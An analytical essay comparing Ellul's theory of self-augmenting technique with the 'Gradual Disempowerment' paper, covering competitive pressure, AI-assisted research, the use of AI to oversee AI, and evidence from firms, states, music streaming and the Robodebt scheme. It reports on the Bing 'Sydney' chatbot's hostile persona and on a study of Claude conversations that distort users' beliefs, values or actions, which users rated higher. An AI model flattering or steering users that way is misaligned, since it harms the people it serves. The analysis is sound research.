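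By 1977 Ellul had withdrawn part of the law. He wrote that geometric growth was better described as "a potentiality", which technique would show only if it developed in a vacuum. In practice he expected it to run into laws and institutions that cannot change several times in a few decades, bureaucracies that stifle research, and a disillusioned public. He quoted G. K. Chesterton's joke about forecasters who see one pig in a litter growing larger than the others and conclude that it will some day be larger than an elephant. He expected imbalances to pile up until the disorder slowed the whole system, and did not think people would deliberately stop it.

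### More scientists for the same progress

Ellul also wrote in *The Technological Society* that the number of scientists had doubled every decade for a century and a half. That makes fifteen doublings, or a 32,768-fold increase. If the world had two million scientists in 1950, it would have had about 61 in 1800. This growth rate seems too high, because the scientific class of the Institut de France had 60 resident members in Paris alone.

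Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, gave a more believable rate in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He found that many measures of the size of science, including the number of journals, had doubled about every fifteen years. That is ten doublings in 150 years, or a 1,024-fold increase, so two million scientists in 1950 would imply nearly 2,000 in 1800. Price argued that even this slower growth could not last, because there would soon be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He expected science to follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential for a long time and then levels off.

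It is odd that Ellul thought the figure supported his argument. If technique were coming to need people less, we would not expect it to need twice as many scientists every ten years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by the amount of research that went into it.

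Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling went on for decades, but EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports that sustaining it came to require 18 times as much research as in 1971, so each unit of research produced about one eighteenth as much progress. Bloom and his co-authors found similar declines in a variety of industries. They estimated that research effort in the United States as a whole has to double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

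Ellul could reply that he never promised progress without people, only without their decisive intervention, and that eighteen times as many interchangeable engineers still decide nothing. I find this consistent but not very satisfying, since an "internal force" should not stop when firms stop hiring engineers. Bloom and his co-authors seem to describe a process that needs more and more human effort to keep the same pace.

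### Does AI make the claim literal?

Ellul recognized that computing depended on people, and he concluded that at a certain stage "man is the decisive curb on development." He reported that programming rose from 10% of the cost of an electronic system in 1950 to roughly 80% in 1973, and that training had supplied fewer than half of the extra staff that data processing needed in 1970.

AI can now do much of this programming, including the programming needed to build AI. If one generation of models does much of the work of building the next, self-augmentation becomes literal. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made one attempt to judge how far this has gone.

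In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from automated research and development, based partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

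Such a speed-up could lead to quite different futures. Suppose each generation of models used to take 12 months and AI cuts this to 6. If the gain happens only once, later generations take 6 months each, and progress is steady at twice the old pace. If every generation halves the time again, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations would fit into two years. Something would obviously prevent this, but Ellul's geometric law is about the second kind of case, and we could not tell from a single doubling of speed which kind we were in.

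The work that AI speeds up least may be the bottleneck. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, published a personal estimate of how much faster AI makes Anthropic's researchers, and his readers discussed this problem in the comments. Suppose a project takes 40 hours, half of them spent on code. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 22.5 hours. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project still takes 20 hours, so output can only double unless something also speeds up the other half. One commenter reported that they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

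The same thing could happen in other sciences. If AI helps a chemist think of ten hypotheses a week but the laboratory can test only two, eight more go untested every week, and a better AI would only lengthen the queue. This is what we would expect from Weitzman's model, in which ideas pile up faster than people can process them.

The backlog should matter less where a computer can do the testing. A computer can test a program in seconds and can check a mathematical proof, but a clinical trial takes as long as the patients take to respond. AI research is in between, because its experiments run on computers but the large ones are slow and expensive. I therefore expect self-augmentation to go furthest in software and mathematics, and to be much slower in medicine.

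Some economists doubt that AI can remove the limit even in principle. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* summarises an argument by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl that no AI could search every combination of ideas. With 266 ideas, there are about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. An AI would not need to search them all, though. A chess program beats people without examining every possible game, and an AI researcher only has to find good combinations faster than human researchers do. According to the article, AI could still speed up innovation for a while in fields that are too large for people to search but not too large for machines.

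Ellul's claim has so far come true only in part. AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI, and none of his examples matches this. But people at Anthropic still decide how much computing power to use for research, and the company's investors and customers still pay for it.

### Using AI to check AI

The 2025 paper comes closest to Ellul on problem-generation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do work that is "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". An organisation that still wants some oversight may then use a second AI to review the first. One of their proposed remedies also uses AI to address a problem AI creates. They suggest developing AI delegates, which would represent a person's interests and could keep up with the competition that is pushing people aside. A tenant whose landlord negotiates through an AI might do better by sending one too, but the landlord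 would then have a reason to buy a better one. Ellul described this kind of contest with the old example of armour and projectiles, in which every improvement to one is a reason to improve the other.

But the chain does not have to go on forever. Suppose an insurer's AI settles 10,000 claims a day and its staff have time to read 100. A second AI picks out the 100 most doubtful claims. The staff can do their job again, although they now depend on the second AI to identify doubtful claims. They can check its selection by reading 50 of the claims it picked and 50 chosen at random from the rest. If they keep finding few mistakes in the random ones, they do not need a third AI.

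This works because the staff can tell a good decision from a bad one. Random checks still work when the AI's output is too fast or too large for people to read in full, but not when even a single case is too complex for them to judge. They would then have to trust one AI's opinion of another, and I think Ellul's worry is much more serious there.

People can also lose the ability to judge. Kulveit and colleagues point out that expecting AI to take over a task gives firms and workers less reason to invest in human skill at it, which makes the switch to AI more likely and more necessary. In the insurer's case, young people stop training as claims assessors because they expect the job to disappear. Ten years later the insurer has nobody who can read the 100 claims, and it needs the third AI after all. This is a better argument for irreversibility than Ellul's comparison with counting, because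 it explains how people lose the means to go back. The loss could even begin before the AI is any good, as long as people expect it to become good.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose remedies that need no additional AI, such as rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions. An insurer under such a rule would have to keep training and paying its assessors, while a rival in a country without the rule could avoid that expense and charge less.

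## Competitive selection: when rivalry removes those who decline

Under competitive selection, an insurer that keeps paying human assessors may lose its customers to a cheaper rival, even if its managers still believe in human judgment. In automatism, managers measure both methods and adopt the better one themselves, whereas competitive selection shrinks their firm even if they use a different measure or never measure anything.

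Automatism and rivalry often lead to the same result, but not always. Suppose the insurer has a legal monopoly. If automatism is correct, its managers will still replace the assessors once they know how much AI would save. If the method spreads through rivalry instead, they may keep the assessors for decades, because nobody can take their customers. Now suppose many insurers compete, but none has worked out what its assessors cost. Automatism doesn't apply, since nobody has compared the methods, but the firms that happen to employ fewer assessors can still charge less and grow.

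Competitive selection also supplies the reason missing from Ellul's comparison of 4 and 3. A firm can judge its methods by how interesting they make the work, but if customers choose insurance by price, doing well by that measure won't keep the firm in business.

### Ellul's dilemma and the 2025 warning

On page 84 of *The Technological Society*, Ellul described a person who relies on traditional, personal or moral means to keep some freedom of choice. This person competes against a power that such means cannot resist, and "must suffer defeat". Someone who accepts technical necessity will win, but only by becoming a slave to technique. Ellul thought countries and political systems face the same dilemma.

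Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at all levels to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is the closest parallel between their paper and Ellul's work.

| | Ellul | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to choose | A person, a country or a political system | Decision-makers at all levels |
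| What refusing means | Relying on traditional, personal or moral means | Keeping people in work and in decisions |
| What happens to those who refuse | Defeat | Displacement, eventually |
| What the winners give up | Their freedom | Much of their control, which passes to AI |

In both Ellul's argument and the argument for gradual disempowerment, people can refuse, but their refusal doesn't change the outcome because somebody else will accept. A firm that beats its rivals by handing its decisions to AI loses power too.

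Ellul allowed no exceptions, and the sentence from *Gradual Disempowerment* is almost as strong. But that sentence comes from the summary, and the section on firms is more careful. There, companies that insist on strict human oversight would "likely" have a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". This weaker claim is easier to defend, since firms can survive a disadvantage. For example, most towns have cafés with waiters as well as vending machines, even though the cafés have higher costs.

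Kulveit and colleagues also explain why AI-run firms would do better. A human expert needs years of training and can't be copied, but a firm can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, and the copies don't tire. Ellul gave much less reason to expect traditional means to lose. For example, he thought people could answer propaganda only with more propaganda, since education and religion were useless against it. This may be true where votes depend mainly on propaganda. But a party that refuses to use it might win votes by being honest, and Ellul did not show that this fails.

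Some of AI's cost advantage over workers may come from the law. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, but few equivalent costs for AI. Suppose a worker costs a firm 100, of which 30 goes to taxes and contributions, and an AI does the same work for 80. The firm saves 20 by switching, even though the worker would cost only 70 without the taxes and contributions. A rival that kept its workers would lose business because of those charges.

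### What efficiency leaves unexplained

A method's efficiency leads people to adopt it only if the benefit reaches those who decide whether to use it, or helps those who adopt it outgrow those who don't. Britain's railways went decades without adopting larger coal wagons that would have benefited the country, because much of the gain would have gone to others.

The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster made this a general objection to functional explanations, which explain a practice by its good effects. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), he held that such an explanation works only if five things are true:

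1. The practice has the effect in question.
2. The effect benefits some group.
3. The people who follow the practice do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognise the effect, or does not know that the practice causes it.
5. The effect keeps the practice going, through a chain of causes that passes through the group.

People usually leave out the fifth. For example, someone might explain the hard chairs in a clinic's waiting room by saying that they help the doctors by discouraging patients with trivial complaints. Even if they do, that benefit doesn't explain why the chairs are there if the clinic bought them because they were cheap and would have kept them whatever the patients did.

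Competition can provide the missing chain of causes. In a hypothetical city, some bakeries bake twice a day purely out of family habit. Their bread is fresher, so they sell more and open new branches, which keep the habit. After thirty years, most of the city's bread comes from bakeries that bake twice a day. The habit has spread because of its effect on sales, even if no baker has ever connected the two.

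Ellul's claim that technique spreads by its own efficiency needs a similar account. Wilkinson, his translator, admitted that Ellul offers no causal mechanisms. The dilemma on page 84 is a partial exception, because in it people who refuse technique lose to those who accept it. But Ellul did not explain how they lose, how long it takes, or when they might not lose.

Explaining technique's spread by competition also changes Ellul's claim, because rivalry favours whatever helps its users grow, which may not be efficient in any wider sense. A dye works that dumps its waste in the river can undercut one that treats it. If the cheaper dye saves customers £1 million a year but the dirty river costs the town £3 million, the winning method is worse overall. Ellul can therefore use competitive selection to explain why people cannot simply refuse a method, but not to show that the method they end up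 with is the most efficient.

### Military and economic competition

In a 2015 article on technological determinism in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that economic and military competition confines the joint development of technology and society to certain paths. He called this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Scholars mostly used "determinism" as a term of criticism, and Dafoe wanted to recover what was right in the idea.

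Dafoe's idea helps to reconcile two groups of scholars who seem to contradict each other. Constructivists study how particular people and interests shape a technology, while determinists emphasise how technology shapes society. Dafoe argued that each can be right under certain conditions, the most important being the scale at which they look. David Noble's history of machine tools illustrates the difference. In one factory over five years, the outcome may depend on whether managers or machinists win an argument about who controls the work. Across many countries over a century, arguments like this may matter less, because factories that pay too much for each part tend to close. (The American aircraft plants that Noble studied had a customer who cared little about cost, so this pressure was weaker there.)

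He also treated competition as one case of a more general process of selection. Constructivist theories can describe other cases, in which customers' tastes or the interests of powerful groups determine which methods last. So the theory doesn't require that money or military strength decide everything, and how much they decide is an empirical question.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe responded to an old remark that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything. He agreed that it opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

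States compete with their institutions as well as their weapons, and *Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) extends the argument to those institutions. It examines how competitive pressure and technology affect the internal structure of states under anarchy, meaning that no government stands above them. On this view, competition can change who governs and how, as well as which tools a government buys.

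The territorial state may have spread partly through competitive selection. In late medieval Europe, kingdoms with fixed borders existed alongside city-states and leagues of trading towns. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argued that the sovereign territorial state's internal organisation gave it an advantage over these other forms. Its rulers could, for example, standardise weights and measures, and such economic reforms went together with a greater capacity to wage war. A merchant might prefer the freedoms of a league of towns, but this would not give the league the money for an army.

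### How fast could rivalry change a market?

Suppose a market contains firms run by people and firms run by AI. Sales grow at a rate of g per year for the human-run firms and g + s for the AI-run firms. If p is the AI-run firms' share of the market, the odds p/(1 − p) equal their sales divided by the human-run firms' sales. The shared growth rate g cancels out of this ratio, so the odds multiply by e^(st) over t years.

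A 1% share of the market means odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% share means odds of 1 to 1, so the odds must multiply by 99. This takes (ln 99)/s, or about 4.6/s, years.

| Growth advantage s | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 120 | 230 | 340 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

How quickly AI-run firms displace their rivals depends heavily on the size of their advantage. At 0.02, competition would take more than two centuries to give them half the market, and almost everything else about the market would change in the meantime. At 0.5, it could happen while someone held a single job. At 0.1, AI-run firms would have only 7% of the market after twenty years, and people might reasonably but wrongly conclude that human management was safe.

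A firm can lose market share and still stay in business, even with growing sales. If g is 0.02, the human-run firms sell two and a half times as much after 46 years as they did at the start, though their share has fallen to half the market. Their owners may be content. But if the firms compete for something that cannot grow, such as land, AI-run firms can gain land only if human-run firms lose it, and the human-run firms' share would fall from 99% of the land to 50%.

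So far no human-run firm in the model has switched to AI. Suppose that they now do so at a rate of 5% a year, because their owners see AI-run firms gaining market share. With the same advantage of 0.1, AI-run firms then reach half the market in about 9 years instead of 46. Their growth alone would have increased their share only a little in that time. The threat of losing customers can therefore change a market long before many firms have lost them, and the owners who respond to it are making decisions, even if they feel they have no alternative.

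A charge on AI-run firms can stop the process. If it reduces their growth by c a year, their advantage becomes s − c, and the odds fall when c exceeds s. With s at 0.1 and c at 0.12, the odds halve about every 35 years, so AI-run firms with half the market would fall to a third in that time. The charge would have to rise whenever better AI increased s. It would also deny customers whatever savings the AI-run firms could have offered.

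This works only if the charge applies everywhere. Suppose two countries each have half of a shared market. One has a charge that keeps all its firms human-run, while the other has no charge and only AI-run firms, whose growth rate is higher by 0.1 a year. After twenty years, the first country's firms have 12% of the market. Its government could also charge imports from AI-run firms, which would protect sales at home but not exports. Much of the activity it wanted to discourage would take place in the other country.

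Ellul's dilemma leaves out the possibility of a rule that binds every competitor. He considered someone who refuses technique while others accept it, and concluded that refusal fails. But if all the insurers in a market must employ human assessors, none of them loses customers by doing so.

### When the more effective method does not take over

The growth model depends on conditions that may not hold. First, the firms must be rivals, so that customers can leave one for another. Two water companies with separate pipes might use very different methods for fifty years without affecting each other.

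A performance advantage also has to last long enough to drive rivals out, and one that they can remove in a few years usually doesn't. If AI-run firms grow 10 percentage points a year faster than human-run firms for five years, and the human-run firms then catch up, the AI-run share rises only from 1% to about 1.6%.

Successful firms must also be able to copy what made them successful. A restaurant that depends on one brilliant cook cannot open ten branches serving the same food, and it loses its advantage when the cook retires. AI meets this condition unusually well because each copy of a system can do what the original does.

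If human-run insurers can buy the same AI as their rivals, its use spreads quickly and the firms survive. If they cannot, its use spreads only as fast as the first adopters grow, and the other firms are more likely to fail. The easier a method is to copy, the less its spread depends on eliminating firms. AI could take over decisions in either case, but it would drive human-run firms out of business only if they could not adopt it themselves.

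Finally, competition removes those who refuse only if they have no protected niche. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but people still compete in tournaments because spectators want to watch people. A licence, a subsidy or loyal customers can also protect a less effective method. Niches vary in size, and one that depends on a subsidy lasts only as long as somebody is willing to pay for it.

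### Two centuries of states adopting technology

If rivalry spreads methods, states should adopt them faster when they have more to fear from one another. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) with data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, from 1820 to 2008. They used more than 90,000 yearly observations of how quickly countries increased their per-person use of each technology.

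They treated the world as more competitive when power was spread more evenly among states. To measure power, they averaged each state's share of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. They then calculated how concentrated these shares were:

concentration = √[(sum of the squared shares − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)],

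where n is the number of states. The result is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has everything. With four states, of which one has 70% of the power and the others 10% each, it is 0.6. The actual figure has varied between 0.22 and 0.42.

Milner and Solstad found that when the concentration of power falls from its average of 0.28 to 0.24, adoption speeds up from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. At the first rate, the number of telephones per person doubles in about 16 years, and at the second in about 12. This supports the view that rivalry matters, since simple automatism gives no reason to expect adoption to depend on how power is distributed. But by the same estimate, a rise in concentration to 0.32 would only slow adoption, to about 2.9% a year, so some of the spread must have other causes, such as people wanting telephones.

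Their explanation starts from the harm that new technology does to somebody, who then asks the government to block it. They write that adoption "is not costless, easy, or automatic", which almost directly contradicts Ellul. They cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. These lobbies try to create protected niches and often succeed.

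A foreign threat gives a government more reason to adopt a technology that a domestic lobby opposes. Suppose canal owners offer a government support worth 10 if it blocks railways, and the railways' future users offer support worth 7 if it does not. The government values avoiding defeat in a dispute with another state at 100, and railways would halve the chance of defeat. In a calm period they reduce it from 4% to 2%, which is worth 2 to the government. Railways are then worth 9 in all, so the government blocks them. In a tense period they reduce it from 10% to 5%, which is worth 5. Railways are then worth 12, so the government builds them. In Milner and Solstad's own model, the lobby's resistance also weakens, because a defeat would hurt canal owners too.

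Their example is Sweden, where by 1853 parliament had been rejecting proposals for state funding of railways for more than 25 years and several private attempts had failed. Opponents argued, among other things, that railways might spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. After the Crimean War broke out, worries about foreign powers dominated the parliamentary session, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15% of its government revenue on building railways.

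The case fits automatism poorly because no new measurement changed the decision. Railways cut the cost of moving freight by more than half, and their military uses had been known for some time. But doing without them had become more dangerous. This is only one case, though, and Sweden might have built its railways in the 1850s anyway, as more lines opened in other countries.

Sweden's leaders also acted before anyone defeated them. They built railways because they recognised what railways could do, so this was not the blind process of the twice-baking bakeries, and Elster's third and fourth conditions do not hold. Most of Milner and Solstad's evidence is probably of this kind. They measured how fast states adopted technologies, not whether slow adopters disappeared. They also note that most countries get most of their technology from abroad, so states can normally copy one another. They can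 do this for a long time without any of them disappearing, and since 1945 conquest has rarely ended a recognised state. Firms go bankrupt far more often than states are conquered, so it is easier to believe that resisters are displaced among firms than among states.

When Milner and Solstad removed televisions and cash machines from the data, the link between concentration and adoption became about 20% stronger. This fits the theory particularly well, because those technologies should help a country very little in a dispute with another state. They also found that changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption, but found no such pattern in the other direction.

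Concentration has only one value each year for the whole world, so the 90,000 observations are far from independent. The link remained, however, when Milner and Solstad repeated the test with 188 yearly averages. It also remained when they measured power without iron production and energy use, which are partly results of technology. A harder problem is that they used technologies that many countries had adopted widely, so their data can show how fast successful technologies spread, but not how often states managed to reject one for good.

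Applying the result to AI requires care. Milner and Solstad say their theory may be less applicable to cutting-edge technology, such as the machines used to make computer chips, because states that have it may keep it from others. A government could then want AI badly and still be unable to get it. They also point out that a few dominant powers can more easily cooperate to restrict a technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology during the Cold War. The universal charge in the growth model would need similar cooperation, which would be easier to arrange among two or three governments than among fifty. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons to use against each other, so their cooperation limited how many states had the technology without ending their own rivalry.

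## How functions pass to machines in the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues give rivalry as only one of their reasons for expecting AI to take over work and decisions. They list separate pressures for the economy, culture and the state, and several of these would act even on a firm or government without rivals. A lonely person who chooses an AI companion over being alone isn't competing with anyone, and a ministry may automate its benefits office simply to save money.

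Using AI is also different from handing decisions to it. Suppose a shop manager asks an AI which supplier is cheapest and then places the order. A year later the AI places the orders and the manager reads a weekly summary. By the third year nobody in the shop knows the suppliers any more. A survey would record AI use in all three years, but the manager kept the decision in the first year, handed it over in the second and could not easily take it back in the third. Most of the available evidence is about use, whereas the argument for gradual disempowerment is about decisions that people hand over and cannot take back.

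### The economy

In the economy, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to give AI decisions about investment, supply chains and the allocation of resources as well as routine tasks. They think AI will eventually make these decisions better and faster than managers. Because AI is easy to copy, investors also have a reason to prefer businesses that rely on it. Further pressure comes from AI operating "in a regulatory vacuum" and from falling investment in human skills.

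"Vacuum" was too strong a word even in January 2025, because the European Union had passed its AI Act the year before. The Act imposes duties on firms that use AI to hire or manage staff. But much of the cost of meeting such duties is fixed, so a large firm can spread it over thousands of decisions, whereas its social security contributions rise with every worker it employs.

Ellul's chapter on the economy, which starts on page 149 of *The Technological Society*, describes a different handover, in which small owners and voters lose their say to specialists. He thought Marx's theory gave the economy the wrong place, as Elwell recounts in the chapter *Technique and the Economy*. For Ellul, technique reshapes the economy too. Modern machinery costs more than most individual owners can afford, so capital collects in large firms, and then in the state. Organisations of that size need forecasts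 and plans, which statisticians, accountants and economists supply using methods that most people cannot follow.

In both accounts people lose influence because they cannot match the methods in use. But Ellul's specialists are people, who spend their salaries in ordinary shops and can go on strike, while an AI that replaced them would do neither. Ellul also expected organisations to train people ever more thoroughly for narrow jobs, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to stop training people.

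### What firms gain, and what they fear

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives still expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Figures like these date quickly, because AI improved a great deal during 2026.

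Fear of rivals probably explains part of the gap. IBM's Institute for Business Value surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025, and 64% agreed that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value of those technologies. The group as a whole reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had brought the expected return. IBM sells AI services, so it benefits if executives worry about falling behind, but it has less to gain from publishing the low rate of return.

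These executives do not fit Ellul's automatism, because they invest before they have the measurements. Competitive selection doesn't describe them either, because they may not have lost any customers. Fear of rivals can spread a method that gives nobody an advantage. Suppose two banks each buy an AI system for £10 million, only because the other might gain from having one. If both systems are useless, each bank has wasted £10 million and neither has an advantage over the other. Both may still buy next year's version for the same reason.

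Some gains are real, however. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, but the agents still decided what to send. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced agents gained most.

Gains on single tasks may not measurably change wages or working hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, but the study ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT appeared.

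People also misjudge what AI does for them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers carry out 246 programming tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the misjudgement still matters because a manager who asks staff whether AI helps will learn only what they believe.

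It is harder to establish whether adopters outgrow their rivals, since successful firms can better afford to experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Babina, Fedyk, He and colleagues (2024) used employees' skills to measure American firms' investment in AI. Between 2010 and 2018, before chatbots, sales grew about 20% more at firms whose AI investment rose by one standard deviation more than others'.

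That is an advantage of roughly 0.022 a year. In the growth model used earlier for AI-run firms, an advantage of that size would take about two centuries to raise a market share from 1% to 50%. The firms grew mainly through new products, and they also hired more people. Current AI may bring a much larger advantage, but only to firms whose rivals cannot buy the same AI.

The evidence on skills is more worrying. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations largely kept their jobs. An accounting firm that hires no juniors in 2025 will have few experienced accountants of its own in 2040. But firms may have cut junior hiring because AI was already doing the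 work, not because they expected it to. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may also have contributed.

None of these studies measured the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes or how much money it spends without supervision. These measures matter most to the argument, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking them.

### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of beliefs, practices and works that compete to be copied. Until now, people have had to do the copying, which limited how harmful a belief could become. A sect whose rules leave its members too weak to work will eventually run short of members. If AI can write, recommend and repeat the sect's teachings, they could keep spreading even with no members.

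This argument needs a further step, because two chatbots that recite the rules to each other harm nobody. The harm begins when such exchanges influence people or direct money or equipment. The danger a machine-made culture could pose therefore depends partly on which other functions people have handed over to machines.

Kulveit and colleagues describe three pressures that would bring AI into culture. First, AI can supply affection, patience and understanding, which people often cannot get from one another. Second, people have had little time to learn its dangers, whereas they learned to recognise mass spam gradually. Third, the more conversation and entertainment pass through AI, the more a person misses by avoiding it. Eventually people might need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they need a lawyer to deal with the legal system. This last pressure works more like the spread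 of QWERTY than like competition between firms, because people who avoid AI lose contact with others even if nobody outperforms them.

Ellul discussed similar issues in his chapter on human techniques (from page 319). His account of amusement fits AI companions better than his account of propaganda does, because propaganda needs an organiser. He thought radio and television offered a refuge from silence and from the inconvenience of neighbours, and that this relief helped people put up with technical life. An AI companion offers the same refuge and also replies to its user.

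### Music that few people play

In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks drew only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. If fraud is still at that level, genuine plays of AI tracks make up about 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

Machines' share of music depends on what we count. They make over half of the tracks uploaded on a busy day, but people still make nearly all of the music that is widely consumed, which is the measure Kulveit and colleagues suggest. A track that costs almost nothing to produce can be worth uploading even if hardly anyone plays it, especially for someone who plans to fake the plays.

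Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so many listeners never come across them. Their low share of streams therefore does not prove that listeners dislike AI music. Deezer's example does show that a company can choose to keep machines out of a function, at least as long as it can detect their work. A rival service could recommend AI tracks, pay less in royalties and charge its subscribers less. The effect of competitive selection depends on whether subscribers would move to that service, which Deezer's figures do not measure.

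AI output can also become training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so later models learned from the text. A few lines of prompting are enough to make Meta's Llama 3.1 405B behave in much the same way.

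Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney as an early case of a cultural pattern that survives because machines easily reproduce it. They seem right that machines copy it easily, but people found Sydney fascinating and passed it on. AI companies also now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour. A stronger example would be a pattern that spread from model to model without anyone taking an interest in it.

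### Conversations with Claude

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with four others, later worked on a study of individual users, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which Anthropic reports came from a single week in December 2025. Itassessed their "situational disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, lead them to value judgments that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their own values.

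The Decoder explains the three kinds with an example from the study. A person having relationship trouble asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude agrees without asking questions, it may distort the person's view of reality. If it tells the person to put self-protection before communication, it may displace the person's own values. If it drafts an angry message that the person sends unchanged, the person has done something they might not have done alone.

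| Severe potential for | Rate | Number in 1.5 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted picture of reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 1,150 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | about 710 |
| Distorted action | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

These rates are low, but they are much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and even a low rate affects many conversations on a popular chatbot. They measure the risk of harm rather than actual harm, because the researchers could not follow people after they closed the chat. They also do not cover companies whose main product is an AI companion, where the problem is probably more common.

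Sharma and colleagues found that people gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, which is more troubling than the rates. A company that trained its model only to please users would therefore risk making the problem worse, and a company that didn't might lose users to it. Rivalry between companies could affect culture most directly through this pressure to please users, although the study does not show that any company has gained customers this way.

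This loss also differs from the one described in the 2025 paper. A person who sends an angry message that Claude wrote can still vote, earn a living and regret sending it. Human influence over culture would weaken only if many people came to rely on AI for their judgments, particularly if they relied on the same few models.

### Ministers, experts and machines

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push governments towards AI as well, because countries that depend on people for defence, economic development or regulation will fall behind countries that give more power to AI. They describe two other pressures that would exist even without foreign rivals. The first is that AI can apply a policy consistently at all hours and may cost less than officials in the long run. The second is that AI gives rulers tighter control, because an AI they control will not take bribes, build up its own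 following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

Tighter control appeals to good governments as well as bad ones. Replacing officials with AI protects citizens from bribery when they apply for a building permit, but it also removes the official who could refuse to carry out an unlawful eviction.

In his chapter on the state (from page 229), Ellul described a conflict between politicians and technicians. In theory, experts set out the options and a minister chooses among them, but Ellul thought the experts usually arrive at only one reasonable solution. The minister can still reject it, but at their own risk and without a good argument.

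Kulveit and colleagues describe almost the same situation with AI in the expert's place. Politicians would still ostensibly make the decisions, but would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. This is perhaps the closest match between the two works across the three domains, because in both the minister signs off on a decision that the expert or the AI has in effect already made.

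As with automatism, though, the best solution depends on the measure used, so a minister who cares more about noise than travel times can reasonably reject a ring road. The minister can also ask a second expert, who may disagree with the first. Asking a second AI is just as easy but helps less if both AIs come from the same company or learned from the same material.

### A handover in Australia

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is a well-documented case of a government taking officials out of a decision, though it used simple arithmetic rather than AI. Before 2015, when someone's benefit records did not match their tax records, staff at the welfare agency looked into the difference. The new system instead spread the person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

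Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The system would spread that income over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate that the agency had paid too much. The person then had to disprove this, sometimes with payslips from years before. The agency went from about 20,000 of these reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

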